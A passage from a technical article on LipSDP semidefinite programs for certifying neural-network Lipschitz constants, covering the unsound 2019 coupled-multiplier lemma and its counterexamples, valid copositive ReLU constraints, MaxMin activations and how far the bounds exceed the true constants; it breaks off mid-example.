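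The "bound" is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, half the true constant. No coupled multiplier gives a smaller value here, because the increments $\Delta u = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta\phi = (0, 1)$ satisfy all three constraints and change the output by 0.5 when the input changes by 1. LipSDP-Network therefore returns 0 and 0.5 for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. LipSDP-Neuron returns the true constant, 1, for both.

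### Why the same coupling works in stability analysis

Revay and colleagues trace LipSDP's coupled multipliers to earlier research on the robust stability of systems with repeated nonlinearities, by Chu and Glover (1999), D'Amato and colleagues (2001), and Kulkarni and Safonov (2002). In such systems, which include recurrent neural networks, the same scalar function appears in several places.

A typical question in that field is whether a system returns to rest after a disturbance. Suppose the state of rest is 0 and $\varphi(0) = 0$. At rest, every neuron then receives the input 0. The analysis compares the current state with the state of rest, so every shifted function is $\varphi$ itself. All the points therefore lie on one graph, and the first three steps of the proof are enough.

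In the ReLU example, the coupling term is 0 for the neuron inputs $(0, 1)$ and for $(-1.5, 0)$, so both states satisfy the inequality when compared with rest. For the difference between them, the term is $-3$, which violates the inequality. This can happen because a quadratic expression can be nonnegative at two vectors and negative at their difference.

For the same reason, the coupled program does prove something about a feed-forward network that has no biases and whose activation satisfies $\varphi(0) = 0$. The input 0 sends 0 to every neuron, so the coupled constraints hold for every pair of inputs of which one is 0. The program then proves

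$$\|f(x) - f(0)\| \le \sqrt\rho\,\|x\| \quad \text{for all } x .$$

This limits how far the output can be from $f(0)$, but not how far apart two other outputs can be. Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 0.1x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 0.1x_2) .$$

The coupling term alone permits $\rho = 0.04$, which gives a supposed Lipschitz bound of 0.2. The inputs of the two ReLUs differ by $0.2x_2$, so $|f(x)|$ is at most $0.2\,\|x\|$. But $f(0, 1) = 0.1$ and $f(-0.1, 1) = 0.2$, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1. This ratio of 1 is five times the supposed bound. Removing the biases from a network therefore does not make LipSDP-Network sound, because two nonzero inputs can still put the neurons at different starting values.

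Other ways of coupling neurons can still be valid. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives coupled constraints that hold for increments, using matrices of a different form.

### Which results of 2019 survive

Lemma 1 is false when $T$ contains coupling terms. Theorems 1 and 2 of the same paper, which use the lemma to derive Lipschitz bounds for networks with one hidden layer and with several, then fail too. For diagonal $T$, both theorems hold and their original proofs are correct as written.

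LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are therefore unaffected. Fazlyab and colleagues' running-time measurements for these two variants are also unaffected, and so are their experimental comparisons of the two with other methods on handwritten-digit classifiers.

One experiment does depend on the false lemma. Fazlyab and colleagues took a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and normally distributed random weights, coupled randomly chosen pairs of neurons, and recorded the bound and the computation time as they added pairs. Their finding that the time grew quadratically with the number of coupled neurons still stands, but the reported bounds are not guaranteed to hold. Each extra pair adds a weight to the minimization, which can lower the minimum but never raise it, whether or not the new constraint is true, so a falling bound is not evidence of growing accuracy.

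The paper's other evidence for accuracy was that, with all couplings included, the bounds nearly coincided with what it calls the naive lower bound, $\|W^\ell W^{\ell-1}\cdots W^0\|_2$. This is the Lipschitz constant the network would have if every neuron had slope 1. In the two-neuron counterexample, though, $W^1W^0 = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the naive lower bound is 0, and LipSDP-Network incorrectly gives 0 as well.

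The example in Fazlyab and colleagues' released code is similarly misleading. LipSDP-Network and LipSDP-Neuron both return 36.482 for it, so LipSDP-Network appears to work. But all the weights are nonnegative, and for such weights the two variants have to agree. If every neuron has slope 1, then $\Delta\phi_i = \Delta u_i$, so all increment points lie on one line of slope 1 and every coupling term is 0. The coupled constraints can never exclude this case, so LipSDP-Network can never return less than the naive lower bound. In this example the naive lower bound equals the true constant, so the false constraints can't make the result too small.

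A test on weights of both signs could have revealed the problem, but only if it searched for two inputs whose outputs are further apart than the reported bound allows. In a comparison with LipSDP-Neuron, a bound that is too low looks like an improvement.

### How the correction spread

Pauli and colleagues published the counterexamples in 2020. In 2023, Wang and Manchester called the original claim false and gave a direct proof of the diagonal case. They write the increments as $\Delta\phi = J\Delta u$, where $J$ is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' chord slopes, all between 0 and 1. For slopes in $[0, 1]$ the weighted sum is then

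$$2\,\Delta\phi^\top T(\Delta u - \Delta\phi) = 2\,\Delta u^\top J\,T\,(I - J)\,\Delta u .$$

If $T$ is diagonal with nonnegative entries, so is the product $J\,T\,(I - J)$, and the sum cannot be negative. A coupling term puts negative entries off the diagonal, and the argument breaks down. For the ReLU counterexample, $J = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ and the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

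which for $\Delta u = (1.5, 1)$ again gives $2 \cdot (-1.5) = -3$. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* likewise keeps $T$ diagonal and says that this is to avoid the counterexamples.

Not everyone had noticed the correction by 2022. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann et al., 2022) used the coupled multipliers again, and three of its authors (Robey, Hassani and Pappas) had also co-authored the 2019 paper. It numbers all the hidden neurons in a single list and couples those at most $\tau$ positions apart. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives LipSDP-Neuron, and the largest possible $\tau$ gives LipSDP-Network. The paper tests values from 0 to 6 on random networks and presents $\tau$ as a way to tighten the bound with little extra computation. For the two-neuron counterexample, $\tau = 1$ already gives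 the invalid bound of 0.

Xue and colleagues later added a footnote saying they learned of the counterexample after publication. In it they concede that in general only $\tau = 0$ certifies the Lipschitz constant, and they describe the original LipSDP claim as "since amended". Their main contribution, splitting the large matrix inequality into smaller ones, does not depend on the coupled constraints being true, so it still works for $\tau = 0$.

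At least three of the original authors have thus acknowledged the error in print, but a January 2023 copy of the 2019 paper still contains the coupled multipliers and the flawed proof. In November 2025, the web page for the released code still described LipSDP-Network as the most accurate variant and gave no warning.

The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues defines $T$ as diagonal, which is valid, but it credits this definition to Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper and does not mention the error. Luo's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, does the same. Readers who follow either reference to an uncorrected copy of the paper, or to the code, will find a supposedly more accurate variant and no warning that it is unsound.

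The code offers five variants. Besides LipSDP-Network, two others couple only some of the neurons. One uses randomly chosen pairs, and the other uses a number of decision variables that the user sets. These two are also unsafe, even though they couple fewer neurons, because a single false constraint was enough to produce the "bound" of 0. Only the `neuron` and `layer` options have been proved valid.

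## Constraints that tie neurons together and are valid

The LipSDP proof does not depend on the multiplier being diagonal. It needs a symmetric matrix $Q$ for which

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\phi \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} Q \begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\phi \end{pmatrix} \ge 0$$

holds for every pair of vectors $u$ and $v$ that could enter the neurons. Any such $Q$ can replace the middle matrix of the program, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. The couplings of 2019 violate this inequality, but others satisfy it. For ReLU, Sahel Vahedi Noori, Bin Hu, Geir Dullerud and Peter Seiler describe all the matrices that do in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*.

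### Every valid constraint for ReLU

Their derivation starts from the fact that a ReLU layer is linear once the signs of its inputs are known. Write $u = D_1 a$ and $v = D_2 b$, where $a$ and $b$ contain the absolute values of the inputs and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices of signs, $+1$ or $-1$. The layer's outputs are $\tfrac12(I + D_1)a$ and $\tfrac12(I + D_2)b$, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\phi \end{pmatrix} = R \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} D_1 & -D_2 \\ \tfrac12(I + D_1) & -\tfrac12(I + D_2) \end{pmatrix}.$$

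For these signs, the constraint requires $z^\top R^\top Q R z \ge 0$ for every vector $z = (a, b)$ with no negative entries. A symmetric matrix with this property is called copositive. Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive, but the converse fails. The introduction's example matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 2 off it, is not positive semidefinite, but it is copositive because $z_1^2 + 4z_1z_2 + z_2^2$ cannot be negative when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both nonnegative.

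Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that $Q$ gives a valid incremental constraint exactly when $R^\top Q R$ is copositive for every choice of $D_1$ and $D_2$. If copositivity fails for some choice, the vector $(a, b)$ that violates it yields two sets of neuron inputs that violate the constraint, so these conditions exclude no valid $Q$.

Requiring semidefiniteness would be too strict, because it would reject even the ordinary slope constraint for one neuron, $2\Delta u\,\Delta\varphi - 2(\Delta\varphi)^2 \ge 0$. If both inputs have the same sign, the left side is 0. If $u = a > 0$ and $v = -b < 0$, then $\Delta u = a + b$ and $\Delta\varphi = a$, so the left side is $2ab$. As a quadratic form in $(a, b)$, $2ab$ has a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, which is copositive but not positive semidefinite.

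### A coupling that holds for increments

While studying this set, the authors found a new inequality for any two ReLUs:

$$(\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta\varphi_1\,\Delta\varphi_2 \ge 0 .$$

The proof uses the fact that each $\Delta\varphi_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta u_i$. If the two input increments have the same sign, so do the output increments, and both terms are nonnegative. If they have opposite signs, then $\Delta\varphi_1\Delta\varphi_2 \ge \Delta u_1\Delta u_2$, and the left side is at least $(\Delta u_1)^2 + (\Delta u_2)^2$.

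This argument assumes only that slopes lie in $[0, 1]$, so the inequality also holds for two tanh neurons, or for one tanh and one ReLU. But no weighted sum of the separate slope constraints implies it, which is another example of the loss in the S-procedure.

To cover many pairs at once, the authors use doubly hyperdominant matrices. The off-diagonal entries of such a matrix are zero or negative, and every row and every column has a nonnegative sum. If $T$ is symmetric and doubly hyperdominant with all row sums equal to zero, it is a sum of terms $\lambda_{ij}(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top$ with $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$. Adding the new inequalities with these weights gives the valid constraint matrix

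$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} T & 0 \\ 0 & S - T \end{pmatrix},$$

where $S$ is the diagonal part of $T$.

The same matrices appeared in the false lemma of 2019, whose multipliers are exactly the symmetric doubly hyperdominant ones. They are legitimate when all the points lie on one curve through the origin. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtain them by adding up the slope inequalities between pairs of such points. The new constraint puts $T$ in a different place. For two neurons, the inequalities compare as follows:

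| | False coupling of 2019 | Valid coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Left side, required to be $\ge 0$ | $2(\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_2)(\Delta\varphi_1 - \Delta\varphi_2) - 2(\Delta\varphi_1 - \Delta\varphi_2)^2$ | $(\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_2)^2 + 2\Delta\varphi_1\Delta\varphi_2$ |
| Value at $\Delta u = (1.5, 1)$, $\Delta\varphi = (0, 1)$ | $-3$ | $0.25$ |
| Consequence when $\Delta u_1 = \Delta u_2$ | the outputs change equally | the outputs do not move in opposite directions |

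### What a valid coupling can gain

The difference $\Delta u_i - \Delta\varphi_i$ also lies between 0 and $\Delta u_i$, so the same proof gives a companion inequality:

$$(\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_2)^2 + 2(\Delta u_1 - \Delta\varphi_1)(\Delta u_2 - \Delta\varphi_2) \ge 0 .$$

A ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons and two outputs shows that such a constraint can improve on LipSDP-Neuron. Let

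$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W^1$ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and their sum is also a unit vector. The output's derivative therefore has norm 1 whether the first neuron, the second, or both are on, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

LipSDP-Neuron gives $\sqrt{9/8} \approx 1.061$. By symmetry we can take $T = tI$. The vector $(0, 1, -1)$ then requires $t \ge \tfrac34$, and vectors of the form $(1, y, y)$ require $\rho \ge 4t^2/(4t - 1)$, which is smallest at $t = \tfrac34$. Here $\Delta u_1 = \Delta u_2 = \Delta x$, so the companion inequality reduces to $(\Delta x - \Delta\varphi_1)(\Delta x - \Delta\varphi_2) \ge 0$. With it, the certificate becomes an exact identity:

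$$\|\Delta f\|^2 = (\Delta x)^2 - \Delta\varphi_1(\Delta x - \Delta\varphi_1) - \Delta\varphi_2(\Delta x - \Delta\varphi_2) - (\Delta x - \Delta\varphi_1)(\Delta x - \Delta\varphi_2) .$$

The three subtracted products are all nonnegative, which proves the bound of 1.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues report a similar improvement for a ReLU network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs:

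$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.575 & 0.420 & 0.050 \\ -0.730 & 0.200 & -1.020 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.120 & -0.630 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.700 \\ -1.300 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product bound is about 2.53.

| Constraints | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (LipSDP-Neuron) | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal and the new coupling | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, relaxed | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

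The largest ratio they found among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the complete set is exact here to the digits given, and LipSDP-Neuron's bound is about 6% too high. With all three neurons on, the network is linear, and calculating the spectral norm of $W^2W^1W^0$ directly also gives 1.1817. The weights also come close to the tie in the previous example, since switching off the second neuron of the first layer gives 1.1804 and switching off the first gives 1.1815.

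The new coupling did not help with this network. Its value so far is that it is known to be valid and takes little compute. The evidence that coupling can tighten a Lipschitz bound comes from one very small example that used the complete set.

### Why the complete set does not scale

For a network with $n$ neurons across all its hidden layers, there are $2^n$ choices for each of $D_1$ and $D_2$, and so $4^n$ copositivity conditions, each on a matrix of size $2n$. The three-neuron example needs 64 conditions, and a network with ten neurons needs more than a million.

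Each condition is also hard to check, since deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. A semidefinite program can instead enforce a stricter condition, that the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, so this replacement is sound, but it may miss some valid constraints. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices up to size 4, which for increments covers only two neurons. The number of conditions is still $4^n$.

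Coupling only small groups of neurons reduces the number of conditions. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the complete set for single points computationally prohibitive across all hidden units. They split the neurons into blocks of limited size, for instance by grouping neurons with similar incoming weights, and impose a smaller family of copositive constraints on each block. They aim to enclose the outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, so their constraints describe one input at a time and do not bound a Lipschitz constant. But a blockwise scheme would also be sound for increments, because a constraint that is valid for a few neurons remains valid inside a larger network. Sixty neurons in blocks of three would need 1,280 conditions instead of $4^{60}$.

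Most other work with copositive constraints also concerns single points. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), Ebihara, Dai and colleagues bound how far the output can move from its value at one chosen input when the input moves by at most a given distance. Their constraints describe the neurons' actual inputs and outputs instead of increments, so the 2019 coupling is valid there, and their copositive multipliers include that coupling as a special case. They also derive a test on the dual program's solution that can confirm that the bound is exact and recover the worst input.

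The single-point version of the complete set, which has $2^n$ conditions instead of $4^n$, has a clearer benefit in recurrent networks. For a feedback loop with four ReLUs, *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* reports that the previously known constraints prove stability up to a gain of about 0.70, and the complete set up to about 1.10. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to constraints that link a ReLU layer's values at different times. For Lipschitz bounds on feed-forward networks, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* reviews several scalable methods, all of which still build on the standard LipSDP inequality.

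### Activations that mix several neurons

Coupling is unavoidable for activations such as GroupSort, MaxMin and Householder, because each output depends on several inputs. GroupSort divides a layer's neurons into groups of equal size and sorts the values within each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. The Householder activation uses a unit vector $h$, which training can adjust. The activation leaves a group's input vector $x$ unchanged if $h^\top x > 0$ and otherwise reflects it to $x - 2hh^\top x$. Choosing $h = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ gives MaxMin. All three activations are 1-Lipschitz, and designers of robust networks like them because they preserve the length of gradients.

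An obvious way to apply LipSDP is to write MaxMin with ReLUs and a linear path around them:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) .$$

Pauli et al. (2024) show that LipSDP then returns $\rho = 2$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt2$ for a function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

The excess arises because the slope constraints omit a relation between the two ReLUs. Their inputs are always opposite numbers, so if one ReLU's chord has slope $s$, the other's has slope $1 - s$. The constraints allow both slopes to be 1, in which case raising $x_1$ by 1 would raise both outputs by 1, a change of length $\sqrt2$. Even the complete set for ReLU could not exclude this case, because two ReLUs with unrelated inputs can produce those increments, and the relation between the inputs comes from MaxMin.

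Pauli and colleagues supply it through sum preservation: sorting a group does not change its sum. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of ones for one group. Then $\mathbf 1^\top\Delta\phi = \mathbf 1^\top\Delta u$, which gives the quadratic equalities

$$(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta u)^2 = (\mathbf 1^\top\Delta\phi)^2 = (\mathbf 1^\top\Delta u)(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta\phi) .$$

Together with the 1-Lipschitz property, $\|\Delta\phi\|^2 \le \|\Delta u\|^2$, they lead to a constraint matrix of the form

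$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} T - 2S & P + S \\ P + S & -T - 2P \end{pmatrix},$$

where, for a single group,

$$T = \lambda I + \gamma\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top, \qquad P = \nu\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top, \qquad S = \tau\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top, \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\nu$ and $\tau$ may have either sign because they multiply equalities. When we insert actual increments, the terms with these weights cancel, leaving $\lambda(\|\Delta u\|^2 - \|\Delta\phi\|^2) \ge 0$. These weights still affect the semidefinite program because its matrix inequality must also hold for vectors that violate sum preservation. If there are several groups, each has its own four weights.

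MaxMin preserves the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and replaces the difference $x_1 - x_2$ with its absolute value. The absolute value has chord slopes in $[-1, 1]$, so MaxMin is an ordinary slope-restricted activation in these rotated coordinates. Similarly, the Householder activation changes only the component along $h$, and its constraints have the same form as MaxMin's, with $I - hh^\top$ in place of $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$.

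In their tests on non-residual networks, Pauli and colleagues got the same bounds with $S = P = 0$. For one hidden layer, the program then looks for the smallest $\rho$ with

$$W^{1\top}W^1 \preceq T \qquad \text{and} \qquad W^{0\top}T\,W^0 \preceq \rho I .$$

Setting $T = \|W^1\|_2^2\,I$ gives the product bound, so optimizing over $T$ never gives a worse one. When the weights are identity matrices, the network is just MaxMin, and setting $T = I$ proves the correct Lipschitz constant of 1.

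Sum preservation can tighten the bound substantially. With $W^0 = (1, -1)^\top$ and $W^1 = (1, 1)$, a MaxMin network computes $\max(x, -x) + \min(x, -x)$, which is always 0. The product bound is 2, and the 1-Lipschitz property alone cannot improve it. With sum preservation, $T = \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ satisfies both conditions with $\rho = 0$.

Pauli and colleagues tested the method on MaxMin networks that classify handwritten digits with more than 96% accuracy. These are some of their Euclidean bounds, with the steepest slope at 200,000 sampled inputs as a lower bound:

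| Network | Sampled lower bound | New constraints | Rewritten with ReLUs | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 5 layers, 32 units each | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 |
| 8 layers, 64 units each | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 32 units each | 267.32 | 17,432 | not reported | 73,405 |

The new constraints gave a lower upper bound than the product of norms in all four networks, by a factor of more than four at 18 layers. Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs gave a higher bound than the product of norms wherever the table has a value for it. For the smallest network, an exhaustive search over sorting patterns gave an upper bound of 22.02, less than 3% below the new method's. At 18 layers, the new bound is 65 times the sampled lower bound, and it is unclear from the experiment how much of that gap comes from looseness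 in the bound and how much from steep regions that the sampling missed.

When Pauli and colleagues measured input changes by the largest change in any pixel, however, the ReLU version gave slightly tighter bounds for two of the four two-layer networks, for example 870.8 against 885.89 with 64 units.

Some networks with these activations do not need a semidefinite program. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) constrains the weights of every layer so that the Lipschitz bound, in the largest-coordinate norm, holds by construction. Pauli and colleagues intend their constraints for networks trained without such weight restrictions. They say this is common for MaxMin because the restrictions can make training prohibitively difficult.

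## How close the bound comes to the true constant

LipSDP's bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant for two reasons. The bound has to hold for every choice of biases, and the S-procedure can loosen the bound when it combines the neurons' constraints. Together these add less than 0.1% for some small trained networks, but it is easy to construct networks for which the bound is large and the true constant is 0.

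### From the true constant to the product bound

Let $L_{\text{bias}}$ be the largest Lipschitz constant that a network with the same weights can have, over all choices of biases. Let

$$L_{\text{slope}} = \max_{D^1, \dots, D^\ell} \|W^\ell D^\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots D^1 W^0\|_2 ,$$

where each $D^k$ is a diagonal matrix with one slope between 0 and 1 for every neuron in hidden layer $k$. A choice of all these slopes is a slope pattern, and $L_{\text{slope}}$ is the value of the worst one. Wang, Prakriya and Jha call it the formal global Lipschitz constant, because it treats the neurons' slopes as independent even if no input produces the worst combination. For slopes in $[0, 1]$, the two new quantities fit between the true constant and LipSDP:

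$$L \;\le\; L_{\text{bias}} \;\le\; L_{\text{slope}} \;\le\; L_{\text{Neuron}} \;\le\; L_{\text{Layer}} \;\le\; L_{\text{product}} .$$

The first inequality holds because the network's own biases are one of the choices. The second holds because, for any two inputs and any biases, each neuron multiplies its input increment by the slope of a chord, so $\Delta f = W^\ell D^\ell \cdots D^1 W^0 \Delta x$ for some slope pattern. The third holds because the increments that a slope pattern produces satisfy every neuron's slope constraint, so LipSDP's certificate also holds for them. The last two inequalities are the earlier comparison of LipSDP-Neuron, LipSDP-Layer and the product bound.

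| Step | Where the gap comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ to $L_{\text{bias}}$ | The network's own biases may not be the worst ones | 1 and 2 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ |
| $L_{\text{bias}}$ to $L_{\text{slope}}$ | No gap for ReLU | |
| $L_{\text{slope}}$ to $L_{\text{Neuron}}$ | The S-procedure is lossy | 1 and 1.061 for the network with output weights 120 degrees apart |
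| $L_{\text{Neuron}}$ to $L_{\text{Layer}}$ | Neurons in a layer differ in scale | 4 and 4.5 for $W^0 = (2,1)^\top$, $W^1 = (1,2)$ |
| $L_{\text{Layer}}$ to $L_{\text{product}}$ | Multiplying norms uses neither monotonicity nor the directions passed between layers | 4.5 and 5 for the same network |

The second gap vanishes for ReLU. With the other slopes fixed, the matrix product is an affine function of any one slope, so its norm is convex in that slope and is largest when the slope is 0 or 1. Some pattern of zeros and ones therefore reaches $L_{\text{slope}}$. For this pattern, we can choose biases layer by layer so that at $x = 0$ every neuron with slope 1 receives the input $+1$ and every neuron with slope 0 receives $-1$. No neuron is at its kink, so near $x = 0$ the network is affine with matrix $W^\ell D^\ell \cdots D^1 W^0$. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least $L_{\text{slope}}$,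 which is also an upper bound, so the two are equal.

For tanh the same construction works only in the limit, because its slope is never exactly 0. Kuang and colleagues use the network $m\,(\tanh x - \tanh(x + t))$, which has $m$ pairs of neurons and $L_{\text{slope}} = m$. The network's slope at $x = 0$ is $m\tanh^2 t$, which is about $0.58\,m$ for $t = 1$ and approaches $m$ as the bias $t$ grows.

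### What the relaxation can lose

Wang, Prakriya and Jha prove a limit on the gap between $L_{\text{slope}}$ and LipSDP-Neuron. It holds for networks with one hidden layer, one output and slopes in $[0, 1]$:

$$L_{\text{slope}} \;\le\; L_{\text{Neuron}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\pi/2}\; L_{\text{slope}} \;\approx\; 1.253\, L_{\text{slope}} .$$

For such a network, let $a_i$ be neuron $i$'s vector of incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The worst slope pattern is then the subset of the vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with the longest sum. Replacing "in" and "out" by signs $s_i = \pm 1$, and adding one more vector $a_0 = a_1 + \dots + a_n$ with its own sign, turns the problem into

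$$L_{\text{slope}}^2 = \tfrac14 \max_{s_i = \pm 1} \sum_{i,j=0}^{n} s_i s_j\, a_i^\top a_j .$$

This problem generalizes Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, and it is NP-hard. The standard relaxation replaces each sign $s_i$ with a unit vector $v_i$ in a higher-dimensional space and each product $s_i s_j$ with $v_i^\top v_j$. This gives a semidefinite program, because the matrices of such inner products are exactly the positive semidefinite matrices with 1s on the diagonal. Its maximum is at least as large as the original problem's, since signs are one-dimensional unit vectors. This semidefinite program is the maximization problem mentioned earlier whose dual is LipSDP-Neuron, so the two have the same value.

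We can bound the loss by using a random plane through the origin to turn the vectors back into signs, with $s_i = 1$ for the vectors on one side and $-1$ for those on the other. The average of $s_i s_j$ is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(v_i^\top v_j)$. Nesterov showed in 1998 that when the matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite, as it is here, the average sum is at least $2/\pi$ of the relaxed value. Some choice of signs gives a sum at least as large as the average, so the relaxed value is at most $\pi/2$ times the true maximum. Taking square roots gives the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$.

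The LipSDP-Neuron bound can exceed $L_{\text{slope}}$ with only three neurons. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, the sum of any one or two of them has length 1 and all three sum to zero, so $L_{\text{slope}} = 1$. LipSDP-Neuron gives $\sqrt{9/8} \approx 1.061$. With many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the ratio of the bound to $L_{\text{slope}}$ rises to about 1.11. With neurons spread evenly over all directions of a high-dimensional input space, it approaches 1.253, so the constant in the theorem cannot be smaller. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2017 result by Briët, Regev and Saket that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP.

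The bound is much closer to the true constant for trained networks than in this worst case, at least when the networks are small. Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8. For networks with 8 and 16 neurons, they could try every slope pattern. The sampled lower bound is the steepest slope at 200,000 random inputs.

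| Hidden neurons | Sampled lower bound | $L_{\text{slope}}$ | LipSDP-Neuron | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 | 11.035 |
| 16 | 8.795 | 8.799 | 8.801 | 13.936 |
| 64 | 11.901 | too slow | 12.573 | 22.501 |
| 128 | 13.030 | too slow | 15.205 | 30.972 |
| 256 | 14.610 | too slow | 18.590 | 35.716 |

The true constant lies between the sampled bound and LipSDP's, so LipSDP is within 0.1% of it for the two smallest networks. With 256 neurons, the two bounds differ by 27%. The relaxation can't explain the whole gap, because $L_{\text{slope}}$ is at least 14.83 by the theorem. The rest must come from the biases or from steep places that the sampling missed, and sampling is more likely to miss them as the number of possible patterns grows.

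With more hidden layers, slopes from different layers multiply each other and the problem is no longer quadratic. In 2022, Wang and colleagues left open whether any guarantee independent of the network holds in this case, and how far $L_{\text{slope}}$ is from $L$. Their measurements for deeper networks use the largest change in any pixel instead of the Euclidean norm, with a semidefinite program built from the same neuron constraints. The program's bound was 1.7 times the sampled lower bound for a network with three weight matrices and 7.4 times for one with eight. For the deeper network, the product of norms was about 10,000 times the program's bound. Nobody knows how much of the factor of 7.4 comes from the program's bound being too high rather than the sampled bound being too low.

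### What ignoring the biases costs

Take the ReLU network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x,$$

with $W^0 = (1, -1)^\top$, $W^1 = (1, -1)$ and no biases. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because only one neuron is on at a time. With biases $(2, 2)$ the same weights give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x)$. Both neurons are on for $x$ between $-2$ and $2$, and the slope there is 2. The LipSDP matrix does not contain the biases, so the bound must be at least 2 for both networks. The product bound is 2 as well, which leaves LipSDP no room to be larger.

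More neurons can make the error larger. Kuang and colleagues consider an even number $n$ of neurons with alternating output weights,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (-1)^i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_i) .$$

If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the function is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, the slope between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has size $n/2$. LipSDP-Neuron gives $n/2$ in both cases, which is exact for alternating biases but infinitely too large, as a ratio, for equal biases. This ReLU example therefore has the same infinite looseness that the paper claims for sine activations, where $n$ neurons with biases alternating between 0 and $\pi$ also cancel completely and the bound is $n$.

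Depth compounds the error. Feeding the identity network's output into another copy of itself, until there are $\ell$ hidden layers, still gives $f(x) = x$. The weight matrices between hidden layers are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with norm 2, and the worst slope pattern has every neuron at slope 1 and the value $2^\ell$. The product bound is also $2^\ell$, so everything in the chain except the true constant equals $2^\ell$. For five hidden layers that is 32 instead of 1.

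Dead neurons, which are off for every input, cause the same problem. The introduction's example $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$ has a true constant of 0, but LipSDP gives $10^6$, the same as the product bound, because in a chain of single neurons the pattern with all slopes 1 reaches the product of the weights. With an outer bias of 1, the network would actually reach this slope, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1000\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$ falls from 1 to 0 between $x = 0$ and $x = 10^{-6}$.

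Kuang and colleagues also describe a less obvious version. Let $z$ be the output of some earlier neuron and consider

$$10^6 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q - p - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - p)\big), \qquad p < q .$$

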